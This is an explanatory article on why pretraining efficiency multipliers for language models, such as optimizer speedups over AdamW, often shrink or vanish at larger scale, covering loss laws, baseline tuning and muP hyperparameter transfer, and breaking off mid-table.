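# Why pretraining efficiency gains measured on small models often fail at frontier scale

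## What a pretraining efficiency multiplier is and how it is measured

Pretraining is the first stage of making a large language model, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next throughout a very large body of text. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions or an agent that writes software. Large pretraining runs take a great deal of money and computing time, so researchers look for ways to get an equally good model with less, such as a better update rule or cleaner data. They usually report success as a multiplier, so a method that reaches the same error with half the data or a third of the computation has a multiplier of two or three.

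Most of these multipliers come from models of about a billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than those leading laboratories train. Many shrink when someone repeats the comparison on a larger model or against a better-tuned version of the standard method (the baseline). Others stay about the same, and some grow. To judge a claim, a reader first needs to know what was compared.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

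Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, fragments that are on average a little shorter than an English word. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A small laboratory model has a few million of them, and a large commercial model has hundreds of billions. At each position in the text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. The negative logarithm is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers compute the loss on held-out text, which was not used in training.

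Some sources report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.53 is a perplexity of about 12.5, the same uncertainty as picking among 12 or 13 equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because good predictions of a text allow a shorter encoding of it.

Loss is a convenient measure because it falls smoothly as models grow, but it doesn't measure ability directly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Loss is a safer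 measure for comparisons within pretraining. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stays the same. This condition holds for a new optimizer but not for a new data recipe, so a loss multiplier for data needs more support.

After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to lower the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns this gradient into an update to the parameters. AdamW, the long-standing default, scales each parameter's update separately. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo transform a layer's whole gradient matrix at once. Before the run starts, researchers also choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how large a step to take), the weight decay (how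 strongly to pull the parameters towards zero) and the batch size. Bad choices can waste much of a run, so any comparison of two methods is also a comparison of two sets of hyperparameters.

### The loss law

The cost of a run, in arithmetic operations, is roughly

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to compute the gradient. Loss then depends on model size and data approximately as

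$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- $A/N^{a}$ is the penalty for a model of finite size.
- $B/D^{b}$ is the penalty for a finite amount of training text.

The constants $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to many real runs. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) made this form standard in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and found that as compute grows, model size and training data should increase in equal proportion. They predicted that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, an earlier model, would do better with the same compute if trained on four times as many tokens. They confirmed this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters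 and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has been a rule of thumb ever since.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the rule from the loss law. Substituting $D = C/6N$ and minimising the loss over $N$ gives a best ratio $D/N$ proportional to $C^{(a-b)/(a+b)}$. This ratio is the same at every budget only if the two exponents are equal. Even a small difference between them makes it change with budget, and small runs give a poor estimate of that change. *Skaling* (2026) compares several fits to one collection of runs. Extrapolated to $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, ten times beyond the data, the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the alternatives give 20 to 40.

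Twenty tokens per parameter is also the best ratio only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to many users prefers a smaller model trained on more tokens, because each answer then costs less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, or about 15 trillion tokens in total.

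### Reading a multiplier off a loss curve

The token multiplier is the number of tokens the baseline needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the new method needs. The compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain, is the same ratio for training compute.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives fitted constants of $E = 1.8172$, $A = 477.82$, $B = 2143.62$, $a = 0.3473$ and $b = 0.3672$. The same paper found that more flexible curves fit its runs better, so these constants are useful mainly for illustration. With them, a baseline model of 1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.529 after 20 billion tokens and 2.449 after 40 billion. If a new optimizer brings a model of the same size to 2.449 after only 20 billion tokens, a horizontal line at that loss crosses the baseline's curve of loss against tokens at 40 billion and the new method's curve at 20 billion, so the token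 multiplier is 2.

For the compute multiplier, the horizontal axis is compute, and the baseline can use the best model size for its budget. The new run used $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The baseline, with its size rebalanced, would need about $2.33 \times 10^{20}$ to reach the same loss of 2.449, so the compute multiplier is 1.94. If each step of the new optimizer takes 10% more compute than a step of AdamW, the multiplier falls to about 1.8. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, draws this gain as a shift of the whole curve to the left, because the same capability takes less compute. The vertical distance between the curves in this example is only 0.08, or 3% of the loss.

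For optimizers, the two multipliers are usually close. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) describes the overhead of matrix-based optimizers as mild. For methods that get more out of a fixed amount of text, one multiplier can show a gain while the other shows a loss.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They made many passes over the text, used models far larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends for that much data, strengthened the weight decay, and averaged the predictions of several independently trained models (an ensemble). They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. But that figure is for the limit in which model size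 and the number of models both go to infinity, so the compute required has no upper bound.

The ensembles they actually trained show how much compute the method takes at finite size. Five models of 300 million parameters, each making 16 passes over the text, took 80 times as much compute as one such model making one pass. By $C = 6ND$, that is about $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget would train a 490-million-parameter model on nearly 10 billion fresh tokens. Even in the infinite limit, the ensemble recipe only matches the result of training on about 1 billion fresh tokens. A laboratory that has run out of text may accept that trade, but one that is short of chips would lose heavily by it, even though both could cite the same paper's "five times more efficient".

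### The multiplier as a function of compute

These definitions allow the multiplier to vary with the compute budget, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function, $f(C)$. If the old method reaches some loss with compute $C$, the new method reaches it with $C/f(C)$. A published multiplier is the value of $f$ at a single budget. In the worked example, the experiment establishes only that $f(2.33 \times 10^{20}) = 1.94$.

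Whether a gain holds at scale depends on how $f$ changes with compute: $f$ can stay flat (a scale-invariant gain), or rise or fall (a scale-dependent one). On a plot of loss against the logarithm of compute, a flat $f$ means the new curve is the old one shifted left. If the curves have different slopes, the horizontal distance between them changes with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured this when they compared the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, with the older LSTM network. Epoch AI reads the transformer's advantage off their curves as 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ operations and 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$.

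Two people can therefore compute different multipliers for the same pair of methods and both be correct, because they evaluate $f$ at different points. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. On the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, the same performance would have taken $10^{26}$, a gain of about 3.3. The company could instead train with the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget of $10^{25}$. If the old methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

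### Why small errors in loss matter

Reading along a horizontal line has a cost. Loss curves are so flat that a small vertical error becomes a large horizontal one. If loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, then a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute that is $1/\alpha$ times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of $\alpha$ as low as 0.05, at which a 2% difference in loss translates into a 40% difference in compute. (That is the first-order formula. Compounding the power law exactly gives nearly 50%.)

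The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to show how little loss separates competing claims. In an optimizer benchmark by Wen and colleagues, Muon's speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as the models grew. At an exponent of 0.05, that fall corresponds to only about 1.2% of the loss. A slightly wrong learning rate for either optimizer can produce a gap that large, and chance can produce one nearly as large. When Kim and colleagues repeated their fits with three random seeds, the estimated limits moved by up to 0.02, which is worth about 17% of compute on the worked example's curve.

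The exponent of 0.05 describes how the total loss falls with compute. Published exponents can be much larger because they describe only the loss above the floor $E$. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), for example, derives a fall of about $C^{-1/6}$ for that part of the loss and finds support for it in the Chinchilla runs. In the worked example, the loss above the floor is 0.71 out of a total of 2.53 and falls with an exponent of 0.178, so the exponent for the total loss is $0.178 \times 0.71/2.53 \approx 0.05$.

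As compute grows, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks, so a given error in loss corresponds to a proportionally larger difference in compute. On the same fitted curve, an error of 0.01 is equivalent to 8% of compute at $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations and a factor of more than 2.5 at $10^{26}$. The second figure depends almost entirely on the estimate of $E$ and deserves little trust, but the equivalent difference in compute grows with scale on any curve with a floor. Differences in loss at the frontier can be small. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for its own models on a fixed set of held-out code. The loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026.

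### The distance between test and use

The training runs behind published multipliers are very small by commercial standards. Gundlach and colleagues used transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted their scaling laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and reserved one size, 268 million, for the final test. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studies networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses, fits its scaling laws to runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations and checks the result with a single run at $10^{20}$. Qiu and colleagues went up to 1.4 billion parameters, which takes about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations at 20 tokens per parameter.

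Frontier runs use around $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic staff have since clarified that this figure includes the stages after pretraining, so the pretraining runs were smaller still. The largest models may exceed $10^{26}$. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, uses a guess of $3 \times 10^{26}$ for Claude Fable 5.0.

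A training budget of $10^{26}$ FLOP is ten million times larger than one of $10^{19}$. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller budget trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, and the larger one trains a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens would be about one part in 90,000 of the larger run's data. Measuring $f$ directly at $10^{26}$ would take a full frontier run with the old method, solely as a baseline.

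## Checking that the baseline was tuned as carefully as the new method

The baseline is often the weakest part of a small-scale comparison, even though running it takes little compute. Researchers may spend months adjusting a new method and then copy the baseline's hyperparameters from an older paper. Part of the gain they report then comes from tuning, which could have improved the baseline too.

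Dividing the reported token multiplier by the speedup that tuning would give the baseline corrects for a poorly tuned baseline. Suppose a new optimizer reaches a certain loss after 20 billion tokens, while AdamW with copied settings needs 40 billion, so the reported multiplier is 2. If better settings would make AdamW 1.6 times faster, tuned AdamW needs only 40/1.6 = 25 billion tokens, and the multiplier falls to 2/1.6 = 1.25. The new optimizer then saves a fifth of the tokens instead of half. If the new optimizer was also poorly tuned, and better settings would make it 1.1 times faster, the multiplier rises to 1.25 × 1.1, or about 1.38.

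### A benchmark that tuned every optimizer

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the published gains remains when AdamW is carefully tuned. They compared eleven optimizers: AdamW; three variants of it that make each update less noisy (NAdamW, Mars and Cautious AdamW); two that use less memory (Lion and Adam-mini); four matrix-based ones (Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion); and Sophia, which estimates the curvature of the loss.

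The models were transformers of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The team trained them on web text, code and mathematics, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter. They compared losses on C4, a public collection of web pages, and only at the end of training, because rankings can change late in a run.

In the first of three tuning phases, the team listed values to try for every hyperparameter of every optimizer. AdamW has eight: the learning rate, the weight decay, the batch size, the warm-up (the number of steps over which the learning rate climbs to its peak), a cap on the size of the gradient, and three constants inside the update rule. They tried every listed value of one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. Then they moved to the next hyperparameter,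 and repeated the cycle until no new value met that threshold. They ran this procedure, called coordinate descent, in six settings: the three smaller models at the Chinchilla ratio, and the 130-million-parameter model at 2, 4 and 8 times that ratio.

In one of these searches, AdamW's starting settings gave a loss of 3.298 on the 300-million-parameter model. Doubling the warm-up brought it to 3.282, and halving the batch size brought it to 3.263. Muon's best loss with the same model size and data was 3.224, which is 0.039 lower. Against AdamW's starting settings, Muon's lead would have been 0.074, nearly twice as large, even though those settings already included the best learning rate.

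The second phase required less tuning because most hyperparameters either made little difference or kept the same best value in every setting. The team retuned only those whose best value changed with model size or data, which were the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, and only the learning rate for Muon. Retuning them for the 300-million and 520-million-parameter models at the higher data ratios gave near-optimal settings for twelve combinations of model size and data.

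For 1.2 billion parameters, the third phase, a full search for every optimizer would have cost too much. The team fitted a formula to the twelve combinations for each hyperparameter that still needed tuning,

$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$$

and used it to predict the best value $h$ for the larger model.

The speedups they report are token multipliers, which they read off a fitted curve of AdamW's loss against training tokens at each model size.

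### Claimed and measured speedups

Several of the earlier papers took their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which sets a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. When Wen and colleagues raised only the learning rate, to 0.008, in a model of that size, AdamW became up to twice as fast. Tuning the learning rate alone can therefore erase a claimed twofold speedup over that baseline.

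The table compares the claims with the results. Wen and colleagues examined how the inventors of the optimizers in the last three rows had tested them, but did not run those optimizers themselves.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Measured speedup | How the earlier comparison differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Not significant below 0.5B parameters | AdamW learning rate of 0.0006 or less; data not fully shuffled |
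| Mars | 2 | About 1.1 | Baseline similar to Sophia's |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | About 1.1 | Baseline similar to Sophia's |
| SOAP | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 at 300M and 520M; 1.1 at 1.2B | Baseline had its own hyperparameter search |
| Muon | 1.3 to 2 | 1.3 to 1.4 in the smaller models; 1.1 at 1.2B | For the claim of 2, low AdamW learning rate and unfinished runs |
| Block-wise learning rate Adam, FOCUS | 2 | Not run | Baseline similar to Sophia's |
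| SWAN, DION | 2 to 3 | Not run | Less data than the Chinchilla ratio |
| SPlus | 2 | Not run | Constant learning rate |

SOAP's inventors were among the few who tuned the baseline's hyperparameters separately, and their claim came closest to the measured value. Muon's first public test, a speed contest on a small GPT model, showed a speedup of 1.3 times. The figure of 2 came later from Moonshot AI. Its scaling experiments ran the baseline, AdamW, at a learning rate of 0.0008 to 0.0009, which Wen and colleagues consider notably low. Essential AI has since put Muon's advantage in tokens at 1.1 to 1.2.

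The first version of the Mars paper itself contained evidence of the problem, in a run where AdamW improved significantly at a learning rate of 0.003.

Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't solve this, because settings that suit one can hurt another. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, 0.5 for Kron and 0.1 for AdamW. Kron beats AdamW only with the higher weight decay, so a researcher who used the customary 0.1 for both would have concluded that Kron is no better than AdamW.

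Small errors in one hyperparameter can also change the ranking. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the team's public log of its runs, includes a test of SOAP on the 520-million-parameter model at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. At its best learning rate, SOAP finished with a loss of 2.899, against 2.906 for Mars. At twice that learning rate, training stayed stable, but SOAP finished at 2.906, level with Mars.

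After tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The four matrix-based optimizers were consistently the fastest on models of up to 520 million parameters, at around 1.3 times AdamW's speed. Their lead over AdamW grew with the amount of data, and SOAP and Kron overtook Muon at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this disagreement mostly to batch size.

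### The decline at 1.2 billion parameters

At the largest size the differences become very small. These are the final losses:

| Data, as a multiple of the Chinchilla ratio | AdamW | NAdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.905 | 2.902 | 2.886 | 2.940 |
| 2 | 2.836 | 2.833 | 2.827 | 2.829 |
| 4 | 2.787 | 2.785 | 2.780 | 2.783 |
| 8 | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.748 | 2.749 |

At 8 times the ratio, Muon's loss is 0.004 lower than AdamW's. Doubling the data at that point would lower AdamW's loss by about 0.03, so Muon's lead equals the gain from training AdamW on about 10% more tokens, which is where the figure of 1.1 comes from. NAdamW, which makes a small change to AdamW's momentum term, does almost exactly as well as Muon. Muon's lead also didn't appear on ten benchmarks, where average accuracy was 67.2% for AdamW, 67.0% for Muon and 66.7% for NAdamW.

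The gap of 0.004 is only slightly larger than 0.003, the team's own threshold for accepting a new hyperparameter value. The tuning at this size was also uneven. The team ran a full search of 20 configurations for AdamW at the Chinchilla ratio, but tried only one or two learning rates per data budget for Muon and one configuration each for NAdamW and SOAP. At 4 times the ratio, Muon finished at 2.780 with a learning rate of 0.004 and at 2.793 with 0.008, so it would have finished behind AdamW if the team had tried only 0.008. SOAP's 2.940 in the first row looks like the result of a bad setting or a bad run, since SOAP beats AdamW in every other row.

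The uneven search probably favours AdamW, so the true multiplier at 1.2 billion parameters could be somewhat above 1.1. Qiu and colleagues go further and attribute the decline itself to badly scaled hyperparameters. But these runs don't support a multiplier of 2.

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues overstate how much the speedup of matrix-based optimizers declines when they call it "inversely proportional to model scale". The measured speedup fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as model size grew about ninefold. Inverse proportionality would have reduced it to about 0.15, meaning that Muon would need more than six times as many tokens as AdamW. Even the part of the speedup above 1 shrank only fourfold, from 0.4 to 0.1. The data support a decline over this range, but four model sizes are too few to establish its mathematical form.

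The same caution applies to the team's extrapolation. They fitted the loss law separately to AdamW and Muon and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio. Their fitted constants give a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon at 140 billion tokens. The two fits have typical errors of 0.003 and 0.005 on the runs used to fit them, so the predicted difference of 0.002 could easily have the wrong sign.

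### Earlier cases

The problem is older than large language models. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested the LSTM, which newer recurrent networks had apparently overtaken. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, the best earlier LSTM result in their comparison was a perplexity of 69.0 (lower is better). The Recurrent Highway Network had reached 65.4, and a network designed by automated search 62.4. Melis and colleagues tuned all three designs with the same automatic tuner, which needed about 1,500 trials for one typical LSTM. With 24 million parameters each, the LSTM reached 58.3, the automatically designed network 59.7 and the Recurrent Highway Network 62.2.

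Tuning lowered the LSTM's perplexity by more than 10 points and the Recurrent Highway Network's by about 3. Melis and colleagues thought the most likely reason for the difference was that the newer network's inventors had already tuned it more extensively, and called this nearly unavoidable when people develop a model. They also retrained their best models from different random starting points and concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 was a robust difference in their setup.

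The transformer, which also appeared in 2017, soon replaced the LSTM, and in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Tuning the baseline removed the gains of two particular successors to the LSTM, but other architectures could still bring a large gain.

Claims about faster optimizers needed a similar correction. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) benchmarked the optimizers of the time on a range of deep learning problems. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, the best optimizer depended on the problem, and unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups. Some gains were real here too. In AlgoPerf, a later competition that tests optimizers across several tasks, matrix-based optimizers and NAdamW, which adds Nesterov momentum to AdamW, trained faster than AdamW.

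Another way to control for tuning is to test different architecture changes with the same hyperparameters. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in a 223-million-parameter model. They used the same hyperparameters for nearly all of them, reasoning that a useful change should work without special tuning. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

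This rule favours the baseline, because people chose the standard settings with the standard model in mind. Narang and colleagues checked how much that mattered for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. After a short training run it had a loss of 2.40, against 2.182 for the ordinary transformer. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two did better than the first. The best reached 2.265, which closed more than half of the gap, partly because that model was slightly larger. The fixed settings had therefore ranked the two designs correctly but exaggerated the difference between them.

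Some of the changes that passed, including SwiGLU and RMSNorm, now belong in the baseline because they are standard in open models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. SwiGLU, a different activation function, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise the signals between layers, lowered it from 1.838 to 1.821.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 changes, most of them newer, and again used one set of hyperparameters for all. They scored each model on average accuracy over twelve tests. Three baseline runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so they treat any gain below 0.5 points as noise. At 1.2 billion parameters, six changes appeared to help, but only two, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant after correcting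 for testing so many at once. HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion parameters on all three random seeds tried.

That is weaker evidence against HybridNorm than it seems, because a different learning rate might have kept it stable. The baseline, too, may well have done better at a different learning rate. Zhao and colleagues' shared rate was 0.0003, but in Wen and colleagues' search, with the same parameter count and batch size and almost the same amount of data, AdamW did best at 0.002, nearly seven times higher. The two groups' models and training text differ, so the best values need not agree.

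In their larger runs, however, seven changes that had scored 0.2 to 0.9 points above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters scored 0.9 to 1.7 points above it at 3 billion. These gains may really grow with size, but all seven comparisons at 3 billion parameters use the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains would look larger than they are.

### What to look for in a paper

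A reader can check most of this in a paper's appendix, starting with the values the researchers tried for each hyperparameter. The appendix should list these for both the baseline and the new method. A statement that both methods "use the same hyperparameters" usually means that only one of them was tuned. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, Ranganath (2026) asks for comparable tuning budgets and for details that papers often omit, such as numerical precision and the rule for capping gradients.

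The best value found for a hyperparameter should lie between the lowest and highest values tried. Wen and colleagues published an AdamW search for a 130-million-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio. Learning rates of 0.004, 0.008 and 0.016 gave losses of 3.550, 3.529 and 3.538, and training collapsed at 0.032. The loss rises on both sides of 0.008, so the search found a minimum. If the search had stopped at 0.004, the best value would have been the highest one tried, and a reader could have guessed that a higher rate would lower AdamW's loss. The search is less conclusive for batch size, because the best value, 128 sequences, was the smallest in the table. The team preferred large batches because their hardware ran inefficiently on small ones.

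Both methods should also get about the same number of trials, because extra trials find better settings and produce more lucky runs. Across five short runs of Narang and colleagues' baseline that differed only by chance, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.005. If variation of that size is normally distributed, the best of 20 equally good configurations will have a loss about 0.005 lower, on average, than the best of three. That difference is larger than Muon's lead over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. Published trial counts also leave out the informal tuning done while the new method was being developed, so even equal counts tend to favour it. Rerunning each method's best configuration with new random seeds removes the effect of lucky runs, but not the advantage of a longer search.

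The baseline's loss should match the best published loss for the same model size, data and tokenizer. (Losses under different tokenizers aren't comparable, because the tokens differ in length.) Wen and colleagues have released their code, settings and training logs, so later papers have an AdamW result to match. This check can expose faults that a hyperparameter search cannot. The Sophia paper did tune AdamW's learning rate, and the value it used was the best one in its software. But that software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made high learning rates unstable and kept the best value low. The baseline's weakness became visible only when another group trained AdamW on properly shuffled data.

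## Retuning at every model size before concluding that a gain shrinks

The best learning rate and weight decay change as a model grows, so even a thorough search at one size doesn't give the right settings for the next. Few researchers have the compute to repeat the search at a billion parameters or more. Most use a rule of thumb to scale up the settings from a smaller model. If the rule suits AdamW better than it suits the new optimizer, the speedup will seem to shrink with size because the new optimizer ran at the wrong settings.

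Hyperparameter transfer means using rules to choose a large model's settings from those of a smaller one. The best-known set of rules is the maximal update parametrization, or muP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021.

### How muP sets the learning rate

A model's width is the number of values it uses internally to represent each token. In a wider layer, each output sums more inputs, so changing every weight by the same amount changes the output more.

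A linear layer multiplies an input $x$ with $d_{in}$ entries by a weight matrix $W$, giving an output $h = Wx$ with $d_{out}$ entries. Qiu and colleagues derive the layer's learning rate $\eta$ in four steps.

1. After one training example, the layer's gradient is $G = \delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the output $h$. The entries of $x$ have about the same size at every width.
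2. The optimizer turns $G$ into an update $Q(G)$ and subtracts $\eta Q(G)$ from $W$. For some other input $x'$, the output then changes by $\Delta h = -\eta\,Q(G)\,x'$.
3. muP requires the entries of $\Delta h$ to have the same typical size at every width. If they shrank with width, a very wide layer would hardly learn. If they grew, training would become unstable.
4. The learning rate must therefore cancel whatever growth or shrinkage with width there is in $Q(G)\,x'$.

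Adam, which is AdamW without the weight decay, divides each entry of the gradient by its own recent size, so every entry of $Q(G)$ is roughly $+1$ or $-1$. Each output then changes by $\eta$ times a sum of $d_{in}$ terms. Because $x$ and $x'$ have both passed through the same earlier layers, their entries are correlated, and the terms mostly add up instead of cancelling. The sum grows in proportion to $d_{in}$, so

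$$\eta_{\text{Adam}} \propto \frac{1}{d_{in}}$$

Muon rescales the gradient matrix so that it acts equally strongly in every direction it affects. For a single example this leaves the product of two vectors of length one, $\delta/\|\delta\|$ and $x^\top/\|x\|$. Multiplying by $x'$ contributes a factor of about $\sqrt{d_{in}}$, and the entries of $\delta/\|\delta\|$ are about $1/\sqrt{d_{out}}$. Keeping the change in output constant then requires

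$$\eta_{\text{Muon}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{d_{out}}{d_{in}}}$$

The two rules lead to very different learning rates. At a width of 512, Qiu and colleagues found the best learning rate to be 0.004 for AdamW and 0.008 for Muon. Tripling the width to 1,536 lowers AdamW's rate in the hidden layers to about 0.0013, but Muon's stays at 0.008 because both dimensions of each hidden matrix have tripled. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon would make the larger model's hidden-layer updates a third of the right size.

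The derivation assumes a very wide layer early in training, and real models depart from those conditions. Qiu and colleagues trained small transformers at widths from 128 to 4,096. For every optimizer, the best learning rate varied less across widths with muP than with the rate left unscaled, but it still drifted for SOAP and some versions of Shampoo. Applying those optimizers to fixed-size blocks within each matrix largely removed the drift, as did rescaling every update to limit how far it can stretch an input.

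The learning rate needs a separate correction for training length. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), AdamW's learning rate transferred across widths under muP, but longer runs of up to 20,000 steps worked better with smaller peak rates. The paper divides the rate by the cube root of the number of steps. Larger models also usually train for longer, so a rule that corrects only for width tends to leave their learning rate too high.

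### Why weight decay has to change too

Modern transformers normalise the signals around most weight matrices, so the loss depends on a matrix's direction and hardly changes when the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an update of a given size turns a matrix with a small norm further than one with a large norm. Updates tend to increase the norm and weight decay reduces it, until the two effects balance. After that, the angle the matrix turns at each step depends mainly on $\eta\lambda$, the product of the learning rate $\eta$ and the weight decay setting $\lambda$.

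That product is also the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step. In Qiu and colleagues' runs at 20 tokens per parameter, the best fraction fell roughly as 1/width. AdamW under muP already follows this scaling, because $\eta$ falls as 1/width while $\lambda$ stays at its usual value. Muon's $\eta$ doesn't fall, so tripling the width with a constant $\lambda$ results in three times too much weight decay.

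The 1/width rule comes from observation, whereas muP's own theory would keep the fraction constant. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) points out that published rules for weight decay conflict. One lowers it in proportion to the amount of data, another lowers it in proportion to the square root of the product of data and model size, and some experiments with scarce data favour more weight decay in larger models. Between Qiu and colleagues' smallest and largest models, width triples while parameters and tokens both grow about sevenfold. Their 1/width rule cuts weight decay to a third over that range, while the two rules based on data would cut it to about a seventh.

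### A speedup that stays at 1.4

Qiu and colleagues then tested whether proper scaling preserves the speedup. They trained four models with the same widths and depths as those in the earlier optimizer benchmark by Wen, Hall and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues count 190 million, 380 million, 640 million and 1.4 billion parameters in these models, and they trained each on 20 tokens of web text per parameter.

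One study tuned every optimizer extensively on the smallest model and checked that no best value lay at the edge of the range tested. AdamW reached a loss of 3.236, Muon and Shampoo 3.178, and SOAP 3.175. For larger models, the study scaled the learning rate according to muP and the weight decay as 1/width for every optimizer, including AdamW. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a compute multiplier of about 1.4 over AdamW at every size.

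When the learning rate and weight decay were left unscaled, the advantage of all three optimizers shrank rapidly as the models grew. Much of the advantage was also lost when only one of the two was scaled. Scaling both as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, left Muon with a multiplier below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters.

To check the transferred settings, the team halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay in the larger models. None of these changes lowered the loss by more than 0.1%, which is how much identical runs differ. At a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 0.1% difference in loss corresponds to about 2% of compute, far too little to raise the gain from 1.1 to 1.4.

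The result has limits. The best learning rate still drifted slowly downwards, and the team warns that its rule may fail at larger sizes. Width only tripled, and depth stayed at 32 layers. Muon's loss at the largest size was probably lower than any AdamW run's, so the last multiplier probably relies on extrapolating the AdamW curve slightly beyond its data. The multiplier also excludes the optimizer's own computation. However, the team regards 1.4 as a lower bound, because matrix-based optimizers gain more from large batches and these were small, at about 130,000 tokens.

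### Three trends for one optimizer

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, based its twofold claim for Muon on scaling experiments by Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Muon 在大语言模型训练中的可扩展性研究*, the Chinese edition of their 2025 report. Their result and the two others cover almost the same range of sizes:

| Experiment | Parameters | How the larger models got their settings | Muon's speedup over AdamW |
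|---|---|---|---|
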